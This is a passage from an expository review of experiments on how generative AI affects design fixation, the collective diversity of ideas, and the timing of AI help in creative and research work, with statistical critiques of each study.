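In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues applied the classic method to AI. In 2023 they asked 60 people with some experience of visual design, mostly students, to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. Everyone had 20 minutes and saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people worked unaided, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use version 4 of the image generator Midjourney, now an old model.

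The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each aid affected four measures. The last two columns show the probability that people did worse with the aid than without it:

| Measure | How they scored it | Image search | AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Share of the example's 14 features found in a sketch | 98% | Over 99% |
| Number | Sketches per person | 98% | 76% |
| Variety | Different kinds of sketch per person | 92% | 86% |
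| Originality | Share of other participants who drew nothing of that kind | 80% | 97% |

These probabilities don't measure the size of the effects, and the drop in originality was tiny. About 14 per cent of the other participants had drawn the same kind of thing as a typical sketch from the unaided group, compared with about 17 per cent for a typical sketch from the AI group. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call the difference negligible, although their abstract lists lower originality among the results. The AI group also drew about a fifth fewer sketches than the unaided group, but prompting had used up some of their time, and the shortfall disappeared once the researchers allowed for how long people had spent sketching.

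Image search increased fixation nearly as much as AI did, and it reduced the number and variety of sketches more. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of looking at pictures while trying to have ideas than about effects specific to AI.

The prompts help explain the fixation. People typed 117 prompts, averaging three and a half words. Forty-four per cent contained a word from the written brief, and 57 per cent contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". Midjourney returned humanoid robots similar to the example in 44 per cent of its images, and people then drew more robots. Sketches shared more features with the example when the images just before them did too (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, because someone already thinking about robots would both ask for them and draw them.

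Some people moved away from the robot but became stuck on something else. One typed "goddess", drew a woman's face from the images that came back, and then drew two more much like it. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. A woman's face shares few features with a robot, so their fixation score does not detect this and may understate how closely people followed the AI.

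Lin and colleagues report that other experiments with generative AI have given conflicting results. People found a system called DesignAID more inspiring than search tools but rated its ideas as less valuable. People who used ChatGPT 3.5 to think of ways to protect a falling egg had more ideas but remained fixated on particular solutions.

### Fixation in language models

Language models fixate too, in that their ideas cluster around familiar ones. Desdevises (2025), in *The paradox of creativity in generative AI*, gave GPT-4o the same egg problem of keeping a hen's egg from breaking in a ten-metre fall. Researchers sort the answers into ten categories, and most people's ideas fall into three: cushioning the fall, slowing it, and protecting the egg. Answers in the other seven, such as changing the egg's properties, count as original.

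In 12 runs, GPT-4o produced a median of 28.5 ideas, while 47 students who had done the task earlier produced a median of 7. About 80 per cent of the model's ideas fell into the three common categories, compared with 71 per cent of the students', but the difference was not significant. When Desdevises compared the model with averages from eight earlier studies, its share of common ideas was significantly higher, but that test resampled the same 12 runs to make 50 data points, so it exaggerates the precision of the model's average. The model also produced a larger number of original ideas, with a median of 6 against 2. A person who wanted the original ideas would have to pick them out from more than 20 ordinary ones, and the model's own ratings wouldn't help, because it scored both kinds as equally creative.

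Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured fixation within a single session. They had 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions each propose ten fitness products, one at a time. They classified every idea by type of fitness, psychological need and product form, and counted how many new categories each further idea added. The average was 1.020 for people and 1.023 for GPT-4o.

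Deng and colleagues compare these figures with a maximum of 3 and conclude that people and GPT-4o both fixate substantially. That maximum is too demanding a benchmark, because someone who picked every category at random would sometimes repeat one and would score about 1.75. People and GPT-4o also score well below 1.75, so the conclusion holds, but the gap is smaller.

The likely cause in a model is that it predicts each piece of text from everything already in the conversation, so its early ideas influence its later ones. If the third fitness product tracks progress with a sensor, the next few probably will too. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* that unbalanced training data and poor prompts can also narrow a model's output.

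### Instructions that work on models but not on people

Deng and colleagues then tried to reduce fixation. They told the model to write ten short idea summaries, revise them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and only then expand them. Its score rose from 1.023 to 1.354. When 83 people followed a similar procedure, they scored 1.035, almost the same as the 1.020 of people who had simply listed ideas (*p* = 0.70). The researchers repeated the model experiments with two newer systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conditions ranked in the same order, and GPT-5.6 Sol fixated no less than GPT-4o.

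They attribute the model's improvement partly to short summaries, which leave less early text to steer what follows, and partly to training, which teaches models to follow instructions, including instructions to depart from what they have just written. For people, they point to experiments in which trying not to think of a white bear keeps the bear in mind, because a person who tries to get away from an idea has to keep remembering what it was.

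The comparison is not quite even, because the model had to make its ideas differ from one another, whereas people had to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version. Someone who turned a running app into a yoga app, and a yoga app into a running app, would have followed the instruction without adding any variety. The participants were also paid online workers, who may have put little effort into revising ideas they had already finished. The result agrees with what Smith and colleagues found in 1993, but a fairer test would give people exactly the same instruction as the model.

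Other work supports the claim that instructions help models. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried 25 prompts on five models across 81 design problems. Some prompts told the model to sort its ideas into categories and then find new ideas outside those categories. Simple prompts could make the ideas more original, although the outputs of different models remained alike. Desdevises had expected such prompts to fail, reasoning that a model can't be steered towards its original ideas if it can't recognise them. It seems that a model can move away from its usual answers even if it can't judge which of the new ones are good.

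De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, build these findings into what they call a human bottleneck framework. Because AI changes too quickly to be a stable starting point, they start from lasting limits in how people think and work together, and ask whether AI eases or worsens each one. For example, AI can ease the fear of being judged, because people will tell a model ideas they wouldn't mention in a meeting. But the fear returns if the group later discusses those ideas in front of senior colleagues.

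De Freitas and colleagues expect AI to worsen fixation in people who accept its output passively. They think the model first offers typical ideas, and reading these then blocks the person's access to less typical ones. The evidence for the first step comes from models, while for the second they rely on Smith's experiments with drawings. They did not observe the full sequence, but it is a reasonable inference. They also cite Deng and colleagues for the claim that instructions barely help people, but Toubia is an author of both papers, so the two don't count as independent support.

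To address individual fixation, they propose changing the model's instructions rather than the person's. They suggest that when designers copy the look of successful work, AI should produce variants that keep the core of a design but change its surface, so that people learn what makes it work without copying how it looks.

### How an AI suggestion differs from a classic example

Like the picture of a cup or a creature, an AI suggestion gives people a specific answer before they have found their own, which is what matters most for fixation. If the memory account is right, it doesn't matter whether the answer came from a psychologist or a language model.

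Smith and colleagues showed participants three examples and took them away after 90 seconds, whereas an assistant can list thirty and leave them on the screen. Sio and colleagues' results suggest that one uncommon idea is the best choice and a long list of common ideas is close to the worst. An assistant also writes its suggestions in finished prose, which will be harder to build on than a colleague's half-formed remark if text works the way images seem to. But unlike participants in the classic experiments, a user can ask for rough notes or a single odd analogy.

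People also choose when to ask, so they can wait until they have some ideas of their own. But Polyak and Balkhyoor's worry about prompts applies here, and the robot prompts support it. An assistant that fits its reply to a question will tend to stay close to the person's existing approach, whereas the most helpful examples in the design studies were uncommon.

A tailored suggestion is also more likely to be correct, which matters more in research than in drawing creatures. No creature is the right answer, so a student who copied a tail gained nothing. Ruth's detector fails for a particular reason, and fixating on that reason would have helped her if the assistant had named it, but fixating on a plausible wrong one would be harmful. If Deng and colleagues are right about where instructions work, she would protect herself better by asking the assistant for several different kinds of explanation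 than by reading one and trying not to be influenced by it.

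## Experiments on AI suggestions and the variety of ideas

Even if an assistant gives Ruth several explanations instead of one, it may give the same ones to other researchers with the same problem. Each researcher would then have a good range of ideas, but the whole group would have hardly more ideas than any one member. To detect this, experimenters have to compare different people's ideas.

### Ten people and a hundred ideas

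Suppose a problem has 100 possible ideas, and ten people each independently pick one at random. The probability that one person doesn't pick a given idea is 0.99, so the probability that none of the ten picks it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. On average, the group picks 100 × (1 − 0.904), or about 9.6, different ideas.

Suppose each of the ten people instead asks an AI that suggests one of the same ten ideas at random. The same calculation gives 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5 different ideas. The group loses variety even if each of the AI's ten ideas is better than average. The loss grows with the size of the group. A hundred people picking at random from all 100 ideas would find about 63 of them, but a hundred people using the AI would find at most ten.

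The loss looks worse on some measures than on others. With ten people, the number of different ideas falls by about a third. The share of people with an idea that nobody else had falls by more than half, from 91 to 39 per cent. The chance that two people chosen at random have different ideas (the Gini–Simpson index) falls only from 99 to 90 per cent.

### How researchers measure diversity

Ideas are rarely identical, so anyone counting distinct ideas has to decide how much two can differ and still be treated as the same. A count also doesn't measure how different the ideas are. Two different toy castles and a lamp are three ideas, and so are a toy castle, a lamp and a musical instrument, although the second set is more varied.

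Many researchers avoid that decision by using text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a direction in space, and gives texts with similar meanings similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their directions coincide and near 0 if the texts have little in common. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with three products for students. The directions for an adjustable book holder and a laptop riser are close together, while the direction for a strap for carrying a water bottle is far from both.

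Researchers can average the similarity of every pair of ideas, or compare each idea with the average of all the others. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, point out that the pairwise measure generalises the Gini–Simpson index. The two would be equal if every pair scored 1 when the ideas were the same and 0 when they were different.

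The average difference between ideas can hide clusters of similar ideas. For example, ten ideas might form two groups of five, identical within each group and unrelated between groups. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 are unrelated, so the average difference is 0.56. Ten ideas that all differ from one another by 0.56 would get the same score, though the first set contains only two distinct ideas and the second contains ten. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore also use a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the ideas. It has many links of zero length in the first set and none in the second.

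Embeddings also pick up style. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), people wrote metaphors with short explanations. When an AI wrote up the explanations of people's own metaphors, the metaphors were about as varied as those of people without AI. But when the metaphors and explanations were measured together, they looked more alike, probably because the AI had given everyone a similar style. Terwiesch and colleagues checked for this by having a language model rewrite all the human and AI product ideas. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the difference in diversity remained, so most of it came from the ideas themselves.

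A high score doesn't mean that the variety is useful, either. Dong and Yakura made one old model's metaphors much more varied by turning up the randomness of its output, but about one word in seven was then gibberish. Texts can also converge in one respect while diverging in another. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite 1,375 student essays in three ways. The essays became much more alike in how they held together, but more varied in the number of perspectives they considered.

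### Stories and toys

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. About nine in ten of those who could request ideas did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

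Raters scored stories as 5.4 per cent more novel when the writer could get one AI idea, and 8.1 per cent more novel with up to five. Writers who had done badly on an earlier test of creativity gained most of the benefit, and the most creative writers gained little. But stories by writers with access to AI were more similar to one another. With one idea, the increase was 10.7 per cent of the range of similarity scores for stories by unaided writers, and with up to five it was 8.9 per cent.

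Those percentages compare the increase in similarity with the range of scores, and are not increases in similarity itself. The unaided stories already scored about 90 out of 100, and AI ideas added less than one point. Doshi and Hauser used the range because embedding scores for short stories on the same topic bunch together near the top of the scale, which makes the effect look tiny in points. The effect is probably best described as modest and clearly detectable. Giving people more suggestions barely reduced it, which isn't surprising, since all the suggestions for a topic came from the same prompt.

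Participants in Lee and Chung's experiments, published the same year, could write their own prompts. They used ChatGPT, a web search or no outside help to solve small problems, such as choosing a gift for a teenage niece or finding a use for an old tennis racket. Pett (2025) reports in *ChatGPT's Creative Side* that judges rated the ChatGPT ideas about 15 per cent more creative on average. The ChatGPT ideas were better as improvements on existing ideas than as departures from them. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the original analysis in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* and got the same results, with effect sizes from *d* = 0.32 to 1.88. This confirms the calculations, but nobody repeated the experiments.

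Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch used the same data to examine how much the ideas differed from one another. In 37 of 45 comparisons, the ideas of people who used ChatGPT were significantly less diverse, according to *New in Nature*, an announcement from the Mack Institute, the research centre where two of them work. The most striking case was a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Ninety-four per cent of the ChatGPT ideas overlapped with others, compared with none of the ideas from people without ChatGPT. Nine of the ChatGPT users independently called their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

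The 94 per cent figure could overstate the loss of variety, because the share of unique ideas drops steeply as a group grows. If 50 people each picked one of ten equally likely ideas, fewer than 1 per cent would have an idea nobody else picked, yet the group would almost certainly still produce all ten. Variety did fall in the toy task, though, where nearly all the ChatGPT ideas clustered around one concept, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

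One experiment showed no clear drop in variety, perhaps because its task allowed little variety to begin with. Meincke and his colleagues also noticed that people often typed similar prompts, so the model's tendencies may explain only part of the convergence. Outside material doesn't always make ideas more alike. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), people who combined their own thinking with web searches produced the most unique concepts. Terwiesch and colleagues acknowledge that Lee and Chung designed their tasks to test individual creativity, and small everyday problems may exaggerate how often people reach the same answer.

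### The average across studies

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI help produced more creative work than people without it (*g* = 0.27, 95% CI 0.02 to 0.53), but their work was less diverse (*g* = −0.86, CI −1.33 to −0.40). If the diversity scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted piece was more like the rest of its group than about 80 per cent of unassisted pieces were like the rest of theirs.

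The diversity figure is based on much less evidence than the size of the meta-analysis suggests. It comes from six comparisons in four studies with 1,017 people, and two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Another of the four studies appears to compare people's stories with stories that models wrote alone, rather than with stories people wrote with AI help. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Without the most extreme result, the average effect shrinks to −0.66, which is still large. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly secure for the conditions that experimenters had tried by May 2025, mostly with GPT-4 or older models.

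Average effects also obscure differences between groups. Members of the public became more creative with AI help (*g* = 0.65), while people with an academic background showed no gain (*g* = −0.06). These groups did different tasks in different studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. If researchers also show no gain, AI help could make their ideas less varied without making them better.

### What a model offers when many people ask

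Terwiesch and colleagues compared people's ideas with those of AI working alone. They took 200 ideas for products costing under $50 from a class of business students in 2021, before chatbots were common, and had GPT-4 generate another 200. College-age Americans then said how likely they were to buy each one. The AI ideas scored higher on average and made up 35 of the top 40.

GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students'. When GPT-4 had only the students' instructions, the average similarity between two of its ideas was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the students. Terwiesch and colleagues found lower diversity in the AI ideas in three earlier studies too, though the size of the gap varied greatly.

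Newer models narrowed the gap. On a scale where the students scored 0.773 for diversity, the original GPT-4 scored 0.585 and a version released a year later scored 0.756. But one later model did worse than any other because it kept proposing desk organisers. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. All the models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before, so it doesn't show how current ones would do.

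These scores describe long lists, where a model has its earlier ideas in context and can avoid repeating them. When Terwiesch and colleagues opened a new session for each idea, GPT-4o's diversity score fell from 0.679 to 0.452, the lowest in the study. Separate sessions are much closer to many researchers each asking an assistant one question, so a model that gives one researcher a varied list may still give every researcher the same first idea.

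Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with scientific hypotheses. The AI's answers were the least varied, and those of people working alone were the most varied. Answers fell in between when people edited an AI draft or had the AI finish their own. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People suggested that a huge cloud was passing, that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that the world was an illusion and its artist was erasing them. Three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

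### When AI ideas add variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite in a larger experiment. They asked 844 volunteers from 48 countries for creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Participants ranked a set of example ideas by creativity before giving their own. In the control group, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the other groups, ChatGPT's ideas replaced a few or many of the human ones. Each participant's idea then became an example for later participants.

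The groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse pool than the control group. A diversity measurement drawn at random from these groups would be higher than one from the control group about 65 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect. Automatic scoring showed no difference in how creative the individual ideas were.

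Members of the control group read each other's ideas, and those ideas grew more alike over successive turns. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas interrupted this convergence by bringing in material from outside the group. The experiment therefore shows that AI examples can be better for variety than other people's examples, but not that they are better than no examples, which is the comparison Doshi and Hauser tested. Holzner and colleagues used the experiment to compare human and AI creativity but left it out of their diversity average of −0.86.

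In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that Doshi and Hauser's writers had converged because they all had effectively the same AI partner. They ran the original prompt for the other-planet story 30 times, and the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had a model write 300 plots as ten invented characters, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 83.

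Ninety-seven people then wrote stories with access to no plots, one plot or up to five from this varied pool. Stories written with access to AI plots were no more alike than those written without it. One analysis found that access to a single plot made stories more diverse, but a more cautious analysis of the same data did not. Wan and Kalman acknowledge that their sample was small, but their results are hard to reconcile with an increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's.

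It is less certain that the characters made the difference, because the new plots came from a newer model than the original ones and no group in the second experiment received plots from the original prompt. Characters also work better on some tasks than on others. Randomly chosen characters made GPT-4o's product ideas almost as diverse as the students', but when Dong and Yakura gave models the backgrounds of real participants, the best model's writing was only about three-quarters as diverse as that of people writing without AI. Wan and Kalman also didn't test whether their writers' stories kept the gain in quality.

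| Experiment | Source of the AI ideas | Comparison group | Diversity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | One fixed prompt per topic | People working alone | Lower |
| Lee and Chung, reanalysed | Participants' own prompts | People with web search or no help | Usually lower |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | ChatGPT ideas mixed with other people's | People who saw only other people's ideas | Higher with many AI ideas |
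| Wan and Kalman | Ten invented characters | People working alone | No clear change |

A formula from Nguyen and colleagues helps to reconcile these results. Let *x* be the share of people who use the AI, and pick two people at random. Both work alone with probability (1 − *x*)², both use the AI with probability *x*², and one does each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The diversity of the whole pool is therefore

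(1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*B*

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided ideas, *A* the average difference between two AI-assisted ideas, and *B* the average difference between an unaided idea and an assisted one.

If *B* is larger than *H*, the first few AI users make the pool more varied, because they bring in ideas that people working alone rarely have. As more people use AI, *A* matters more, and if it is low enough, variety falls again. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't vary the share of people using AI, but similar logic may explain their result, since AI ideas added something to a pool of human ideas that was converging.

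The formula also suggests that the loss would be hard to notice at first. In the example of the ten favourites, *H* and *B* are both 0.99 and *A* is 0.90, so the total is 0.99 − 0.09*x*². When half the group uses the AI, the loss is only a quarter of what it would be if everyone did.

A researcher's use of an assistant probably falls between these experiments. Ruth would describe her detector and paste in her own results, which should make the replies more varied than replies to one fixed prompt. But Lee and Chung's participants also wrote their own prompts and still converged on similar ideas, so we can't assume that ordinary differences in wording will keep ideas varied.

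### When lost variety matters

If the assistant's first suggestion to Ruth is right, she is no worse off if other people received it too. The same is true of a group that needs only one good answer and can recognize it.

The loss of variety matters more if a field depends on many people trying different things. Suppose every idea in the earlier example has the same small chance of working, and the group wants as many different working ideas as possible. For ten people, the ideas the AI favours would have to be about one and a half times as likely to work to make up for the drop from 9.6 ideas to 6.5. For 100 people, they would have to be more than six times as likely. An advantage that big is possible, since GPT-4's product ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to reach the top tenth. But those rankings came from what shoppers said they would buy. Whether a scientific hypothesis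 is true doesn't depend on its appeal, so the advantage could be much smaller in science.

Similar ideas also tend to fail together. If eleven laboratories with Ruth's problem all accept the same assistant's explanation, a funder will see their agreement as good evidence for it, even if it is wrong. Their agreement is closer to a single opinion than to eleven independent conclusions.

Not every lost idea is valuable, though. In the product study, the student ideas least like any of GPT-4's tended to be the ones people least wanted to buy. Some duplication is also useful in science because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes.

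Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. If Ruth ignored the assistant's most promising suggestion to keep the field varied, she would bear the loss herself, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

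## Experiments that vary when and how AI help is given

Ruth is unlikely to give up her assistant to keep the field varied, but she can choose when to consult it and what to ask it for. Several experiments have varied the timing or the kind of help, and they mostly concern two of the possible harms: an AI's suggestions crowding out a person's own ideas, and quick answers cutting preparation short.

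### Thinking alone before asking

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 online participants for arguments supporting a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. On average, the first group spent about ten minutes on the task and the second about twelve.

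The late group submitted 5.6 ideas on average and the early group 3.9, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). The clearest results were in how people felt about their work. The late group rated their ownership of the ideas at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the early group. The early group also became less confident in their creativity during the task, while the late group's confidence hardly changed. One person in the early group said the AI was so fast that there seemed no point in putting in the thought.

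Qin and colleagues report in their abstract that early AI use reduced the number of original ideas, but nobody judged originality. They instead measured how much the wording of each person's ideas overlapped with the AI's suggestions. The overlap was larger in the early group (*d* = 0.75), but part of that difference comes from the design. The late group wrote three ideas before seeing any suggestions, so they couldn't have copied those three, which made up more than half of their average total. Their average overlap would have been lower even if the AI had influenced their later ideas as strongly as it influenced the early group's.

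The design may also explain the number of ideas. Everyone had to submit at least three, so an early user could take three from the AI and stop. Late users already had three when the AI became available, so any ideas they took from it added to their total.

The variety of ideas within each person's list did not differ significantly between groups (*p* = 0.19), and the early group's lists were slightly more varied. If early suggestions had caused fixation, those lists should have been less varied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early access makes people rely on an AI and feel less like authors, but weak evidence that it narrows their thinking.

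Qin and colleagues suggest building an "incubation mode" into assistants, which would withhold help at first and encourage people to think alone. In Wallas's terms this is preparation, because the person keeps working on the problem. The mode would protect Ruth's first weeks of failed attempts, but it wouldn't give her a break from the problem.

### Before or after a team chooses

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) put 444 students at a Chinese university into 148 teams of three and randomly assigned each team to one of five schedules of access to the same AI, DeepSeek V3.2. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map, into new products. The teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes checking their work. Four experts who didn't know the teams' schedules then scored every proposal,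 mainly for originality.

| AI access | Average score | Ideas written down before selection | Of these, the team's own | Proposals submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| During search | 4.88 | 19.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| During search, with a warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| During selection | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Teams that had AI for 15 minutes during search scored higher than teams that had it for 15 minutes during selection (*g* = 0.62, *p* = 0.018). Teams that had it during selection did not score significantly higher than teams without AI, though they asked it nearly as many questions as the teams that had it during search.

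Huang and colleagues argue that the important moment is the screen, when a team compares its ideas and discards most of them. The team compares an AI idea with the others if it arrives before the screen, but accepts a later one without comparison because little time is left and the team would rather spend it developing proposals than comparing them again.

Their model makes this precise. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, AI ideas are as good on average as human ones, and a team keeps its best two. The best two of four ideas will be 0.66 standard deviations above the average idea, and the best two of twenty will be 1.64 above it. Now suppose a team with four ideas keeps its best two and then adds two AI ideas without comparing them. Its proposals will average only 0.33. In general, early access beats late access by

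[*M*(*n* + *a*) − *M*(*n*)] + [*r* / (*k* + *r*)] × [*M*(*n*) − *μ*]

where *M* is the average quality of the *k* best ideas in a pool of the given size, *n* is the number of ideas the team has of its own, *a* is the number the AI adds during search, *r* is the number of late AI ideas the team keeps, and *μ* is the quality of an average idea. The first term is the benefit of choosing from a bigger pool, 0.98 in the example. The second is the harm from adding ideas unscreened, 0.33. The full model has a third term for development time, since a team with more proposals has less time for each.

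The data support the first term better than the second. Late teams mostly replaced their earlier ideas instead of adding to them. Only 5 per cent of the text they submitted matched anything they had written or discussed before selection, compared with 22 per cent for teams without AI. This seems to have done them little harm, because experts scored proposals that dated from before selection no higher than later ones. However, the late teams lacked a large pool of ideas to choose from.

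When Huang and colleagues put realistic numbers into the model, it predicted that a pool of twenty ideas instead of four would raise scores by 0.46 points. The actual gain was 0.49. This match is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the model assumes that the twenty ideas are independent and that teams always recognise their best ones. Ideas from a single AI tend to be alike, so twenty of them should be worth fewer than twenty independent ideas.

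Teams with continuous access did as well as teams with access during search alone, with a difference of −0.007 points (confidence interval −0.27 to 0.26). During selection, teams that had used the AI from the start used it mainly to develop the ideas they had. Only 11 per cent of their questions sought new ideas, compared with 29 per cent for teams using it for the first time. These results favour leaving an assistant on, but no team took a break, so the experiment shows only that constant access did not harm the quality of 40 minutes' continuous work.

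There are other reasons for caution. The researchers instructed the AI to produce as many ideas as possible during search and to help refine them during selection, so teams with early and late access used assistants with different instructions. The experts agreed with one another only modestly. The difference between early and late access is statistically significant under the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers chose in advance, but not under the strictest corrections.

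In research, one excellent idea can be worth more than three good ones, so a team's best proposal may be a better measure than its average. Late teams' best proposals scored 0.43 points higher than those of teams without AI, and the early teams' lead over the late teams shrank to 0.22 points (*p* = 0.055). If Ruth consults an assistant late, it could still give her a better idea than she had, provided she can recognize it. Another AI would be a poor judge of that, since ten language models' scores for the same proposals showed no difference between early and late access.

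### Why the two results can both be right

Huang and colleagues see no conflict with the writing experiment. They think it is about fixation and has no bearing on the screen, because both groups of writers got the AI before selecting anything.

A simpler reason is that the two experiments measured different things. The early teams would have looked very unoriginal by the writing experiment's measure. They wrote down a third as many ideas of their own as teams without AI, and 65 per cent of the sentences they submitted closely matched something the AI had told them. Experts still liked their products. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) reports a similar result among 75 people, some of whom could request AI ideas at any time. A person and the AI together did better than a person alone, but the person's own ideas did not improve.

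Some of this reliance seems unnecessary. One set of early teams saw a warning under every reply that the AI's output was only a starting point and might be wrong. The share of sentences that closely matched the AI's fell from 65 to 47 per cent, and the scores did not fall significantly, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss.

Together, the two experiments suggest an order of work that neither tested. Ruth would first write down every explanation she could think of for her detector's failure, then ask the assistant for more, and only then compare them all and choose which to test. That way, she would have some ideas that the AI had not influenced to weigh against its suggestions.

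It's less certain that the screen itself matters, rather than the timing. Every team began selecting at minute 15, so teams that got the AI after the screen also got it late in the session. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose varying the screen and the timing separately. They point out that late teams and teams with continuous access had the AI during the same minutes of selection but used it quite differently, which timing alone can't explain.

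### Ideas, execution and expertise

Both experiments ended with short pieces of text, but in design, carrying out an idea takes much longer than describing it. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 192 students to design a poster promoting a rural county in China. The students spent about 10 minutes on ideas and sketches and about 27 minutes producing the poster. They had an image generator in the first stage, the second, both or neither. The researchers treated the 84 design students as experts and the rest as novices.

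Having AI in the first stage made sketches more novel. For students who had it only in that stage, the gain was 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. Experts and novices gained about equally. Both groups also tried more ideas, which Hou and colleagues take as a sign that AI reduced fixation. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues had found more fixation with AI images, but they measured it by counting features copied from an example. The two findings are compatible because a designer can try more ideas than usual and still copy features from every picture.

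The judges may have rated the AI-aided work as more novel partly because it looked more polished, since they were comparing computer-generated images with ten-minute sketches. A second experiment with 120 professional designers somewhat supports this explanation. Professionals who had AI only in the first stage led the unaided group by 2.7 points for novelty at the end of that stage. The unaided group closed the gap by about 1.1 points while producing the final design, which still left the AI group with a sizeable lead of about 1.6 points.

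In the second stage, AI continued to help novices. Design students with AI took 57 per cent longer than those without it, and professionals took nearly 15 minutes longer, but neither group's work improved significantly. In both experiments, the experts who had AI made more revisions. Hou and colleagues conclude that these experts were fixated on their usual methods and struggled to fit the AI's output into them. Experts could also revise more because they notice more that needs fixing.

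The extra time is better established than the lack of benefit. The professionals' novelty scores rose by about 0.6 points with AI in the second stage, but with 30 people in each group, that rise could be due to chance, or the study could have missed a larger one. Among the students, experts and novices did not differ significantly in their novelty gains. The result also may not extend to research, because an image generator replaces a whole picture, while a coding agent can change a few lines of an experiment and leave the rest unchanged.

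### An AI that asks questions

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people in Britain for new uses for car parts, such as cameras or speakers. One group worked alone and another had an ordinary chatbot. In the other three groups, people wrote a first idea unaided, and then GPT-4.1 rewrote it, suggested alternatives and improvements, or asked questions, depending on the group. Four people with experience in a car manufacturer's innovation department scored the ideas for originality and usefulness.

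| What the AI did | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.1 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.0 | 41 |
| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.2 | 58 |
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.7 | 60 |

Diversity here is how far each idea was from the average of the others in its group. Rewriting produced the highest quality and the least diversity. Questions also led to better ideas than working alone (*d* = 0.36), and these ideas were much more diverse than the rewritten ones (*d* = 0.76).

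In a sample of 20 conversations from each group, nine in ten people whose ideas the AI had rewritten accepted the new version without adding anything. People who received suggestions mostly added details that the AI had already proposed. Everyone in the group that the AI asked questions developed their idea substantially, and 40 per cent also added something new.

The AI in the question group also offered analogies and facts about what the car parts could do, so we can't credit the questions alone. One person had proposed using a car's cameras for video calls. When the AI mentioned that the cameras worked in low light, the person turned the idea into a security system. This is an example of a cue that helps because the person already has an idea to attach it to.

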